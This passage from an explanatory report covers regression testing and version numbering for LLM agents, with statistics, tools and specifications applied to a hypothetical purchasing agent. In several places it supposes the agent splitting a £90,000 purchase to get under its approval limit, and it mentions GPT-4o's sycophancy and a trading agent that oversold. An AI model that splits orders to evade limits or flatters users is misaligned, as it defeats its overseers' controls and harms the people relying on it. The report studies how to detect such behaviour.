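Most of these revisions changed more than one line. The skills behind the tests had grown by a median of 123 words, so the gain might have come from the rest of the new text. Wang and colleagues checked this on four models. Adding only the line with the rule to the old text produced about two thirds of the full effect, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

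Following a rule in a written answer is easier than acting on it, so the researchers next gave 80 tasks to four agents that could run commands and write files in an isolated copy of the repository. The share of runs in which the agent took the required action, such as running the command or opening the file, rose by 23 percentage points. Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used then assessed the finished work of three of the agents, and the share they found correct rose by 10 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, the rise was 6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from no effect with 72 pairs of results.

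In those runs, the text of the skill was already in the prompt. Real harnesses usually show the model only the name and description of each skill, and the agent opens the full text if it decides it needs it. With on-demand loading, the rise in the required action shrank from 0.23 to 0.12, so about half of the gain remained (plausible range 28% to 75%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain of 0.19, while the three open models kept about 38% of theirs. Part of the loss probably comes from the test setup, which displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of any file, so agents that opened the new skill saw the added rule only about 70% of the time.

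An edit can also affect requests it was not meant for. After a rule was added, six models used its command or file name 2 to 6 percentage points more often on requests that didn't need the rule. Removing a rule also had a large effect, lowering compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 on each of eight models. If someone tidying the purchasing agent's skills cuts a line because the agent always does what it says, the agent may stop doing it.

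The models answered without extended reasoning, and many were small, so stronger models with reasoning switched on might behave differently. Within the model families tested, though, newer generations gained about as much from an added rule as older ones.

### The many edits that do little

The three incidents are a selected sample, because companies publish explanations when something has gone badly wrong in public, not when a reworded sentence made no difference. The incidents show that an edit that looks minor can do serious damage, but not how often this happens.

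The skills experiment partly supports the objection, because it tested each rule on requests chosen to need it. Wang and colleagues also looked at later changes to the same files and estimated that only about 25% of that work needed the added rule. If the rule has no effect on the rest, the average gain falls from 0.41 to about 0.10 in single answers, and from 0.23 to about 0.06 in agents' actions. Revisions that changed only prose or examples moved compliance with the skill's existing rules by only 0.017. A rule about a command or file that the old text already mentioned added 0.08.

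The best evidence on ordinary updates comes from *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for coding agents, using the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The agent resolved a task if its repair passed all the tests. The researchers ran each task twice per release, 3,500 runs in all, and hosted the model on their own server so that no provider could change it.

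The share of tasks resolved averaged 30.5%, with no reliable trend from the first release to the last. The correlation between release order and score was 0.21, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The number of lines changed in a release didn't predict its score either.

Individual releases scored anywhere from 23% to 39%, and some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which. Ben Sghaier and colleagues are too confident in attributing the swings to the updates and not to chance. They base this on two runs of the same task giving the same result 87.7% of the time. If the other 12.3% of tasks change their result between identical runs, the score of one release will vary by about 2.5 points from chance alone. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then typically differ by about 10 points, compared with the observed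 gap of 16. The study's figures for single releases also conflict, with the rise in one release's consumption given as 52% in one place and 139% in another.

Other comparisons of harnesses also found small or uncertain effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of 2 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, but with 50 tasks, most were not distinguishable from zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. If replacing a whole harness often has so little effect, most edits to one are unlikely to have more.

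Some effects are much larger than those averages. Liu and Han found that one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a single harness. When the model could read only a small amount of text at once, the better configuration raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger limit, the two configurations scored about the same on those kinds of task. A team that tested only with the larger limit would have missed this effect.

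An agent can also change a great deal on one measure while its score on another stays steady. Qwen Code's share of resolved tasks stayed flat between the first releases and the last, but its use of tokens, the small chunks of text that providers usually charge for, rose by more than 70%. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none of them ran the agent on realistic tasks or set a limit on tokens, so they would not have flagged the increase.

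Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that the part of the harness being edited is a better guide to risk than the size of the edit. They single out the code that formats requests to the model and the code that manages what the model reads. This is plausible, and the Claude Code bug was in that kind of code. But their statistics support it only weakly. They compared ten parts of the harness on nine measures and three outcomes, which makes up to 270 combinations. Chance alone would make about 13 of those look significant at the usual 5% level, and they list six significant results for changes from one release to the next.

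The purchasing agent's behaviour could easily change without its average score showing it. Suppose one request in a hundred is for more than £50,000, and the company adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to complete each request without unnecessary questions. On the other 99 requests, the agent might just be a little quicker, and any test set of typical orders would show an improvement or no change. On the hundredth, the same line could lead it to split a £90,000 purchase in two instead of asking a person.

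## Testing whether behaviour has changed

Before the company releases version 1.1.0 of the purchasing agent, the team has to find out whether it does the job worse than version 1.0.0. The team collects purchase requests and writes rules for handling them, such as ordering the right item and quantity from an approved supplier and checking the register before ordering. It then gives the requests to the agent in a test copy of the ordering system. A run passes if it meets every rule.

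### Comparing pass rates

An agent's results vary from run to run, so the team should compare pass rates (the share of runs that pass). Suppose the true pass rate is 92% for version 1.0.0 and 87% for version 1.1.0. If the team ran one request once through each version, both would pass about 80% of the time (0.92 × 0.87), showing no difference. About 7% of the time, only version 1.1.0 would pass, so the worse version would look better.

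More runs reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, so the company has to decide how large a fall it would accept, called the margin. A margin of five points might be fine for missing cost codes, which a clerk can fix in a minute, but far too large for orders to the wrong supplier. The budget holder should set the margin, since the company bears the loss, and should set it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a month on version 1.1.0 and sees a fall of four points will probably decide that four points is acceptable.

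From the two pass rates, the team can calculate a range of plausible falls. The version is "not worse" if the whole range lies below the margin, and "worse" if the range reaches the margin but lies entirely above zero. Any other result is "undecided". Here are three invented results for a margin of 5 points, where version 1.0.0 passed 423 of 460 runs (92%):

| Passes by 1.1.0, out of 460 | Fall, in points | Plausible range | Verdict |
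|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 0.9 | −2.2 to 3.9 | Not worse |
| 411 | 2.6 | −0.5 to 5.8 | Undecided |
| 400 | 5.0 | 1.7 to 8.3 | Worse |

The true fall will be below the range in about 5% of such tests and above it in another 5%. "Not worse" only means not worse by more than the company agreed to accept. Each new version should be compared with the approved baseline as well as the latest release, because small falls can add up over many releases.

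Most test software reports only pass or fail, so people tend to read "we found no significant difference" as good news. But with only 20 runs of each version, a test would find no significant difference after almost any change. A third verdict, "undecided", makes the team either collect more evidence or ask someone to accept the risk knowingly.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs each version needs is:

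n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old pass rate and p₂ is the lower rate that the team wants to detect. From standard tables, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has got worse, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ (80% power).

For a fall from 92% to 87%, the first term is 2.487², or 6.18. The term in square brackets is 0.0736 + 0.1131 = 0.1867, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The team therefore needs about 460 runs of each version. For a fall from 92% to 89%, the squared difference is 0.0009, and the number rises to about 1,180. Because the difference is squared, halving the fall the team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

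Even with 460 runs, a true fall of 5 points will get the verdict "worse" only about 80% of the time, "undecided" about 15% and "not worse" about 5%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running 46 requests ten times each gives 460 runs but much less information than 460 different requests, because runs of the same request tend to end the same way. Giving both versions the same requests helps if they fail on largely the same ones, because the measured difference between them then varies less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the team needs only about half as many requests.

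Published comparisons are often inconclusive. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive public versions of a simple coding agent, most of them model upgrades, on the same 250 real bug reports. Nine pairs showed a clear improvement and eleven were inconclusive. Half of all the differences were smaller than five points.

The team can't save much by running only the tests that a change affects, because it can't easily tell which ones those are. In ordinary software, tools can trace which tests use an edited line of code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent doesn't show which test questions it affects. For example, a new prompt line about invoices could change how the agent picks suppliers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore proposes a compact, frozen set of cases drawn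 from the system's core work and past failures. The team reruns the whole set whenever the model, prompts or document search changes, or when the documents themselves change in a major way. It then compares the results with earlier ones, checking for newly broken rules and ignoring differences in wording.

### Actions that must never happen

A margin makes sense for mistakes that the company can tolerate at some rate. But the budget holder won't accept any rate of some actions, such as splitting a £90,000 purchase in two to get under the limit. For these, it is useful to ask how much a series of clean runs proves.

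If the agent splits orders in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 5%, so after 300 clean runs the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, after n clean runs the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

This is a weak guarantee for a busy agent. If the purchasing agent handles 2,000 requests a year, a 1% rate would mean 20 split orders a year. The team would need 6,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one a year.

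The team can get a tighter bound by choosing which requests to test. Suppose the agent only splits orders on requests above £50,000, and one request in a hundred is that large. Then 300 clean runs on large requests bound the rate at 1% of those, or one in 10,000 of all requests, which is at most one split order every five years. This bound depends on the team being right about which requests lead the agent to split orders. Where code can enforce the rule, for example by having the harness hold a second order to the same supplier on the same day, it will usually protect the company better than any number of clean runs.

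If even one test run does the forbidden thing, the team should find out why before it calculates anything.

### False alarms from many tests

A test report usually contains many scores, such as supplier choice, quantities, delivery dates and cost per order. If a report has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a new version that is no worse in any respect will still fail at least one of them about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The figure is lower if the scores overlap. A team that gets a false alarm at most releases soon starts to dismiss alarms, including real ones.

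The team can choose one or two main scores in advance and use the rest only to decide where to look more closely. Alternatively, it can apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the 20 results from the strongest evidence of a fall to the weakest. The strongest has to meet a limit of 0.05 ÷ 20, the next 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. However, at the strictest limit, detecting a fall from 92% to 87% takes about 990 runs of each version instead of 460, so testing fewer scores reduces the number of runs needed.

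### AgentAssay and the cost of repeated runs

Repeated testing can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of 50 test scenarios run 100 times each, at $5 to $15 for a complex run. Checking one new version once would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

AgentAssay is an open-source tool that returns the same three verdicts and turns them into release decisions. A failure blocks the release, a pass allows it if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behaviour, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. Suppose an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time and passes 90% of its test runs. The low end of the plausible range for its true pass rate is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs, the low end is just above 85%, so the verdict is a pass.

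The tool saves money mainly by stopping early, using a method that statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score, so the team doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. The score compares two possibilities, for instance that the agent still passes 90% of the time or that it has fallen to 80%. Each pass lowers the score by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69, so one failure cancels about six passes. If the score falls to −2.25, the tool reports that the agent is fine, and if it rises to 2.89, that the agent has got worse. Twenty passes in a row are enough to end the test.

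Bhardwaj tried this on four models and three kinds of task (shopping, customer support and writing code). The average check stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, and its cost fell 77.6%, from 28.7 to 6.4 cents. Token use presumably fell by about the same proportion.

The saving is real, but it comes from an easy case in which every agent passed every run, so each check ended as soon as the method allowed. By Wald's formula, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would need about 54 runs on average. The baseline of 100 runs is also about right only for testing one version against a fixed standard. Comparing two measured versions with pass rates of 90% and 80%, at the 90% power that AgentAssay aims for, takes about 210 runs of each.

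AgentAssay also turns each run into a fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. Comparing average fingerprints can reveal a change that doesn't affect the pass rate, such as the growth in Qwen Code's token use. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time when pass rates detected none. But no version in the experiment had a known fault, so we can't tell how many of those detections were false alarms. Tests with deliberately damaged agents are still to come.

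The advertised saving of 100% comes from analysing stored records instead of running the agent. This is useful for checking whether the current version has ever broken a rule, but the paper proves that it can't show whether a new version is worse, because the new version hasn't produced any records yet. The team still has to run the new version, but it can reuse the old version's results, which saves half of the runs.

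The tool's rule for comparing two versions also has a flaw. The tool reports a regression only if the measured fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. When the true fall equals the margin, the measured fall will be below the margin about half the time, so the tool will miss about half of such regressions however many runs it makes. A team that wants to catch a fall of 5 points therefore needs a margin below 5 points.

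### Replaying a recorded failure

Some tests need very few new runs because they start from a past event. Suppose the agent split the £90,000 purchase and the team has added a harness rule to block such splits. Running the same request again proves little, since the agent may not try to split the order this time.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every call to a model or a tool during a run, with its input and output. Developers can later replay the run, taking most steps from the record and running only the steps they choose live. In the split-order example, the replay would supply the model's recorded decision to place two orders, and the new harness code would have to refuse the second.

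The replay test was tried on six small incidents built by its developers. In one, someone asked for a trade worth about $1,000 and the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the replay failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. A simpler test that took every step from the record failed all three versions of the code, because it never ran the changed code.

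The models in these incidents were simulations that always answered the same way, so the experiment doesn't show how well replay handles a real model's variation. Each recording also covers only one input. When Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, the replay tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them were undetectable by any test built from those recordings. For example, the tests might miss a change to a £50,000 limit if the only recorded order was for £90,000.

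A similar method works for prompts. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that reloads the first steps of an earlier run and continues live from there, so a developer can see the effect of a reworded instruction without the earlier steps varying too. The live part still needs repeated runs because the model's output can vary each time.

### What old logs settle about a proposed change

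When an agent has worked for a year, the company can use its large log to ask what would have happened in each episode under a proposed change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays each episode up to the first point where the new rule would have led to a different action. It then sorts the episodes by whether they would have gone as before, stopped, or continued differently.

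Suppose the company wants to lower the purchasing agent's limit from £50,000 to £30,000. If an order above the limit is for a single item, the harness will hand the request to a person. If the order has several lines, the harness will return it and ask the agent for a smaller one. The log (with invented counts) holds 1,000 episodes:

| Under the £30,000 limit, the episode would | Episodes | What the log shows |
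|---|---|---|
| Go as before, since no order exceeds £30,000 | 940 | 19 wrong orders |
| Stop and go to a person | 45 | Everything up to the stop |
| Continue differently, with the agent revising its order | 15 | Nothing after the order comes back |

The company can read the outcomes of the 940 from the log. For the 45, it has to decide how to count a handover, perhaps as no wrong order but half an hour of somebody's time. It also has to check whether anything went wrong before the stop, which requires a log that records when each mistake happened. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a log with that detail could support a claim that harm stayed below 6.4%, while a log without it could only support a claim that harm stayed below 15.9%.

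The log doesn't show what the agent would have done in the remaining 15 episodes. It might have dropped a line, picked a cheaper supplier or split the order. Assuming nothing had gone wrong before the 45 stops, there would be 19 wrong orders in 1,000 if none of these episodes ended badly, and 34 if all 15 did. When the budget holder's ceiling is 30, the log isn't enough to decide.

The team can then run only those 15 episodes in a test copy of the system, starting from the point where the order came back. Running each one ten times takes 150 runs, far fewer than testing the new limit on all 1,000 requests. If two of the 15 went wrong on average, the total would be about 21, comfortably under the ceiling, though the team should allow for chance in a sample that small.

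Zhao and colleagues found that a log of 7,200 episodes from an agent in a test environment was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two changes. For one change, the log was compatible with a harm rate anywhere from 10% to 45%, and the maximum allowed was 25%. They then reran only the episodes that the log had left open and reached the same decisions as live tests of both changes, approving one and declining the other. This took about half the agent calls of a live test large enough to reach those decisions reliably. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and it assumes that the log already exists. The agents all used open-weight models from one family, so the reduction in calls may differ for other models.

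Replay assumes that nothing else changes, so a provider that updates its serving software in the same week can spoil the comparison. It also assumes that the agent isn't told about the change before it takes effect. When Zhao and colleagues announced a new rule in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the old logs predicted. The purchasing agent's log is therefore informative if the new limit is only in the harness. If someone also writes "£30,000" into the system prompt, the agent reads it on every request, and the company can't assume that any of the 940 episodes would go as before.

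Testing a model upgrade requires fresh runs from the first step, because logs from the old model can't show how the new one will behave. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 episodes, it reproduced none of the episodes.

### What tests miss

All of these methods measure only what the team thought to test. OpenAI's launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, and Anthropic's didn't leave a session idle for an hour. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that there is no accepted standard for when an agent's test suite is large enough. Ordinary software has rough measures, such as the share of code lines that the tests run, but these don't cover an agent's choices of tool or its use of memory, so developers rely on judgement. The paper also cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered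 security, speed, privacy and similar requirements.

Many failures don't show in the final result. If the purchasing agent skipped the register check and still picked an approved supplier, the order would look correct. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend testing the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, as well as the outcome. Tools for recording trajectories are common, but developers rarely turn what they see in the recordings into automatic tests.

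Rare situations are hard to cover because test requests usually come from ordinary work. A situation that arises once in 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being absent from a random sample of 460. If the team adds rare cases, it should report their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the pass rate.

A language model used as a grader can also be wrong, and more often for some agents than for others, though teams tend to assume that a fixed grader treats every version alike. Li tested three models as graders, showing each a bug report and an agent's proposed repair but not the results of the project's own tests. For a typical agent, two of the graders accepted about 66% of the repairs that failed those tests, and the third, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 40%. The rate varied widely between agents, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol. Failed repairs from stronger agents were more likely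 to be accepted, perhaps because they look more convincing.

This can make a new version look better than it is. In one case, the share of bugs an agent fixed fell by 0.4 points under a new configuration, a change indistinguishable from zero, but two of the graders reported clear gains of 8 and 9.6 points. Across 60 comparisons (three graders and 20 pairs of versions), the graders reported eight clear improvements where the tests were inconclusive. Six of the eight had at least a small measured gain, so some may have been real. The graders never reported a clear fall where the tests showed a clear gain, or the reverse, so the main risk is overconfidence.

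Teams often have people label some of the old version's results to measure how often the grader is wrong, then use those error rates to correct the new version's score. In Li's data, this raised the average error in a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, because the correction magnifies the effect of differences in how the grader treats the two versions. If a grader accepts 90% of good results and 60% of bad ones, the correction divides by the gap between those rates, 0.3. If the grader's different treatment of the new version adds 3 points to its score, the corrected score is wrong by 10.

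Re-marking a fixed set of old results shows whether the grader has changed, for example after a model update, but it would not reveal this problem either, because the error comes from the new version's work. Li recommends having people label a sample of both versions' current results on the same tasks. Once people had labelled 80 tasks, adding the grader's scores narrowed the uncertainty by only 5%.

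Code can mark most of the purchasing agent's work, since the log records the supplier, the amount and the register lookup. Bhardwaj also advises using fixed checks wherever possible. A model might still have to judge whether the agent's emails to suppliers are clear and polite, and someone at the company should read a sample of them from both versions.

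## Deciding whether a change is major, minor or patch

After testing, the team has to give the new version a number. There is no agreed standard for numbering agent versions. Three open specifications cover how agents communicate with each other, how they connect to tools and how developers package agent skills, but none defines a major, minor or patch change to an agent's behaviour.

### What the specifications require

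The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies work together. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, skills and address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which sets out the current format, requires the card to include the agent's version, but its only guidance is the example "1.0.0". An earlier A2A specification left the version's format "up to the provider". The card has no field for the agent's model, tools or permissions. If a supplier moved its sales agent to a new model, the purchasing company's agent could learn of the change from the card only if the supplier chose to raise the version number. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* advises publishers to raise it when they change a skill's identifier, the agent's address or its listed capabilities, but a new model changes none of these.

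The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools offered by programs called servers. The protocol's version is a date, currently 2026-07-28, which is updated only for incompatible changes. The MCP server registry requires a unique version for each server release. It recommends semantic versioning but accepts any text, and if it can't read the text as a semantic version, it marks the release as the latest one.

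Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists what the definition of an individual tool may contain, including a name, a description and input and output formats, but the list does not include a version. In May 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 36 accepted or final changes to the protocol, none of them about tool versions. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes an open proposal to keep tool names stable across minor versions and require a new major version for an incompatible change to a tool's inputs or outputs. This would help the people who maintain the harness more than it would help the agent because, as the software blog tianpan.co (2026) points out, the model is given a tool's name and description but not its version number.

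Skills have even fewer rules. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name and a description. The word "version" appears only in an example of the extra details an author may add.

### What existing numbers tell a buyer

With no shared rules, publishers use version numbers in very different ways. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,497 software engineering skills from four online marketplaces. Only one, ClawHub, showed version information. Most of its skills had stopped changing after their first release, and 969 had a single version. Twelve had more than 20 versions, and one had 72. When the researchers read the histories of skills with many versions, they found that some had really developed, others had mostly gained documentation, and some had been released again and again by their publishers with no substantive change. A skill's version number is therefore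 a poor guide to how much work has gone into it.

Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, are more systematic, but some define the numbers loosely. AI SDK's *Versioning*, in its version 4 documentation, defines a patch as "new features and bug fixes", although semantic versioning requires a new feature to raise the MINOR number. It defines a minor release as a blog post that gathers recent features into one announcement. A developer who accepts every patch automatically, expecting only bug fixes, will also get new features.

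Strands Agents, an open-source framework, follows semantic versioning with some exceptions. A minor version may contain a small incompatible change if it affects only people who adopt a new feature. Experimental features may change between minor versions, so the project tells developers who use them to pin an exact version. Its main promise is that existing code should keep working after a minor or patch upgrade, but this does not cover the behaviour of the resulting agent. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning would not have broken this promise, since no customer's code stopped working.

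Buyers can learn even less about compatibility from commercial model numbers. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 looks small, but the newer model wrote more, and Anthropic tried to shorten its output with an instruction, which the company withdrew four days later. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 without a change of name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model released under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company that moved its agent from Fable to Mythos would change the safeguards, but the version number would still be 5.2.

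### Four competing rules

Most published advice extends the original rules of semantic versioning and looks at the interface. A2A Registry's *Agent Versioning and Lifecycle Management*, from a commercial directory of agents, defines the numbers this way:

- PATCH covers bug fixes, prompt refinements and speed improvements that leave the agent's inputs and outputs alone.
- MINOR covers new skills, new optional inputs and extra output fields.
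- MAJOR covers changed input or output formats, removed skills and "fundamentally altered behavior".

Adobe's *Prompt Versioning* (2026) applies a similar rule to prompts. It treats a change to the output format or core task as breaking, but not clearer wording or a small adjustment of tone. The interface rule is easy to apply if the publisher has declared the interface, as MCP Toolbox for Databases' *Versioning Policy* does before it defines a breaking change. The declared interface there includes the names of the tools in its ready-made configurations. But the rule misses harm that leaves the format intact, as when the ticket-routing agent began sending the billing team's tickets to the platform team. A2A Registry's phrase about altered behaviour would cover that case, but the page doesn't define "fundamentally".

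A second rule bases the version number on test results rather than the size of the edit. In tianpan.co's *The AI Changelog Problem*, the team runs a fixed set of real examples on every prompt edit and computes the version number from the difference in results. A one-character edit that alters the results of 12% of the examples is MAJOR, while a complete rewrite that leaves the results unchanged is a PATCH.

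The rule's weakness is that results can change by chance. The purchasing agent passes about 92% of its runs. If every request had that chance of passing, two runs of an unchanged version 1.0.0 would disagree on about 15% of requests (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so releasing the same agent twice could count as a major change. The figure is lower if a few hard requests cause most of the failures, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues' coding agent varied nearly as much between identical runs. The blog recommends 20 to 50 examples for each main use, which is enough to catch only large falls in the pass rate. The rule works better if the team sets a margin in advance and uses the verdicts "worse", "not worse" and "undecided" instead of counting changed results.

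The third rule, based on powers and safeguards, comes from work on approval. Wee's mandate record lists an agent's purpose, limits and safeguards, and a company can check each change against that list. A change is major if it lets the agent do, spend or remember more than the approved baseline allowed, or if it removes a safeguard. A change that lets the agent read more of the company's own data is minor, and any other change is a patch. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* is stricter and would revoke an agent's access after any change to its skills or tools. The powers rule catches changes that no test would flag, but it classes a change that seriously reduces quality as a patch.

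The fourth approach is to number prompts separately from the software. *ADR-045 — Prompt versioning is independent of package SemVer* (2026) describes how Chemigram, a small software project, numbers its prompts v1, v2 and so on, and bases the software's version number on its interface. The developers might revise a prompt five times without changing the interface, and raising the software's number each time would make that number less informative. Separate numbers also make it easy to compare v3 of a prompt with v2 on the same tests. The project rejected dates because they are harder to read, and editing prompts in place because behaviour would change silently.

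Chemigram lists new prompt versions in its change log, and usually releases prompt-only changes as patches. The project reasons that a new prompt doesn't break anyone's code, since the agent "just behaves slightly differently". That may be true of its own agent, but for an agent that spends money, a slight difference in behaviour can matter more than broken code, which people usually notice quickly.

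tianpan.co's *What Semantic Versioning Actually Means for AI Agents* takes the separation further, with one version for the agent's reasoning structure and others for its prompts and policies, its model and its tools. Such a label shows which part changed between two running copies, but it duplicates the release manifest and doesn't tell anyone whether the change was safe.

### The rules applied to ten changes

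The table applies the rules to ten possible changes to version 1.0.0 of the purchasing agent. The last column shows whether a separate prompt number would go up.

| Change | Interface rule | Test rule | Powers rule | New prompt number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in the system prompt | Patch | Patch if results hold | Patch | Yes |
| Reworded instruction | Patch | Patch to major, by result | Patch | Yes |
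| Reply-length limit in the system prompt | Patch | Patch to major, by result | Patch | Yes |
| Order field "amount" renamed "total" | Major | Major | Patch | No |
| New read-only tool for looking up past prices | Minor | Minor | Minor | No |
| Order limit raised to £75,000 | Minor | Patch if no test request is above £50,000 | Major | No |
| New model snapshot | Patch, or major if output changes significantly | Minor or major | Major if the model's judgement is a safeguard | No |
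| Lower reasoning effort | Patch | Patch to major, by result | Patch | No |
| Memory switched on | Minor | Patch if every test starts with an empty memory | Major | No |
| Security fix that rejects unlisted delivery addresses | Patch | Patch, or major if it blocks valid orders | Patch | No |

The higher spending limit shows how badly a single rule can fail. If the test set contains only ordinary orders, the new limit changes no results, so the test rule classifies it as a patch. In the blog's process, a patch with good results goes live automatically, so the agent could spend up to 50% more on each order without anyone having approved the increase.

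Renaming the field is the opposite case. It breaks the ordering system, so it is plainly major for dependents, but it gives the agent no new power. It could still disable a safeguard. If the harness enforces the £50,000 limit by reading a field called "amount", and treats a missing field as zero, every order will pass the check after the renaming. Anyone applying the powers rule therefore has to check which parts of the software read the field.

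Memory looks harmless under the interface and test rules because callers can ignore it and an agent tested from a fresh start each time has nothing to remember. Its effect appears only after weeks of use, when one bad note about splitting large purchases can influence many later orders.

The two tianpan.co posts give conflicting answers for the security fix. One lists tightening a guardrail as a patch. The other calls a small prompt edit a breaking change if an order-routing agent declines 8% more orders after it. If the company has just opened a warehouse and nobody has added it to the address list, the fix will stop valid orders to that site, even though the security team would class it as a patch.

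### Tool descriptions and repaired mistakes

Some common changes are hard to classify even when people agree on what changed. One is rewording a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding whether and how to call the tool. API Evangelist's *How do I version an MCP server without breaking agents?* (2026), a guide for tool publishers, treats any rewritten description as a breaking change. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a platform that puts changed instructions in its lightest category. The platform sends them to the model during the next call, and the model adjusts without the user knowing. If tools are added, the model suggests reconnecting. It stops and asks the user to reconnect only if a change is incompatible.

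Both sides accept that new wording changes how the model uses a tool. For an agent that spends money, API Evangelist's view is safer. If a supplier adds "use express delivery where available" to the description of its ordering tool, the purchasing agent might start paying for express delivery on every order, although nobody at the company changed anything. MCProspero's approach is convenient for a user who wants the latest instructions, and no caller has to fix anything.

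However, treating every rewording as major would lead to frequent major releases, many just to fix typos, and people would stop paying attention. API Evangelist's more practical advice is to give a changed description the same notice as a changed input format. Notice seems rare at present. Of the 369 MCP server projects API Evangelist examined, all published by the companies behind the services, only one mentioned a withdrawal date in its main documentation file.

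Fixes are also hard to classify. Adobe counts a fix as non-breaking if it makes the prompt behave as its author originally intended, but dependents may have adapted to the mistake. If an agent has been rounding every order up to a full box, the warehouse may plan its stock around full boxes, and a corrected version would leave it short. The documentation of nanohub-mcp, software for building tool servers, warns that correcting a default value changes the behavior of every call that omits it.

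### The dispute over a new model

Sources disagree most about how to number a model swap. Under A2A Registry's guidance, a swap isn't breaking in itself and needs a major version number only if output quality or format changes significantly. *The AI Changelog Problem* lists a switch to a more capable model as minor. *What Semantic Versioning Actually Means for AI Agents*, on the same blog, counts a model change that shifts behaviour as breaking and requires the full set of tests.

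There is a good practical case for treating a model swap as a minor change. Dependents usually don't have to change their code, and a provider's retirement schedule forces a swap every year or so. If each swap were major, the major version number would go up whenever the provider retired a model, and dependents would learn to accept major releases without reading the notes. There is also some evidence that upgrades rarely make overall results worse. None of Li's 20 comparisons of successive agent versions showed a clear decline, though more than half were inconclusive.

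The case for full testing is that a new model can change any decision the agent makes. In Zhao and colleagues' test, for example, the new model reproduced none of the old model's episodes. A better average can also hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the purchasing agent improves on 40 kinds of order and gets worse on one, the department that places that kind of order will see only the decline.

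These positions conflict less than they seem to, because how to number a release and how much to test it are separate decisions. A team can run every test on a new model and still call the release minor if dependents don't need to change anything. The conflict comes from the blog's process, which uses the version number to decide how much scrutiny a release gets.

A new model may also need re-approval, depending on what the company relied on the old model to do by itself. The harness enforces the £50,000 limit and the register check whichever model is running, but it doesn't stop the agent from splitting a £90,000 purchase in two to stay under the limit. Only the old model's judgement prevented that, and the new model may not make the same choice. Replacing the model therefore replaces a safeguard, even though the mandate record looks the same. A harness rule against split orders would make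 the swap much less risky.

### One label or two

A single version number has to serve both dependents, who want to know whether an update will break their work, and approvers, who want to know whether the agent has become riskier than the version they accepted. For the ten changes, the two answers often differ. Renaming a field, for example, matters a great deal to dependents but very little to approvers, while raising the order limit matters mainly to approvers.

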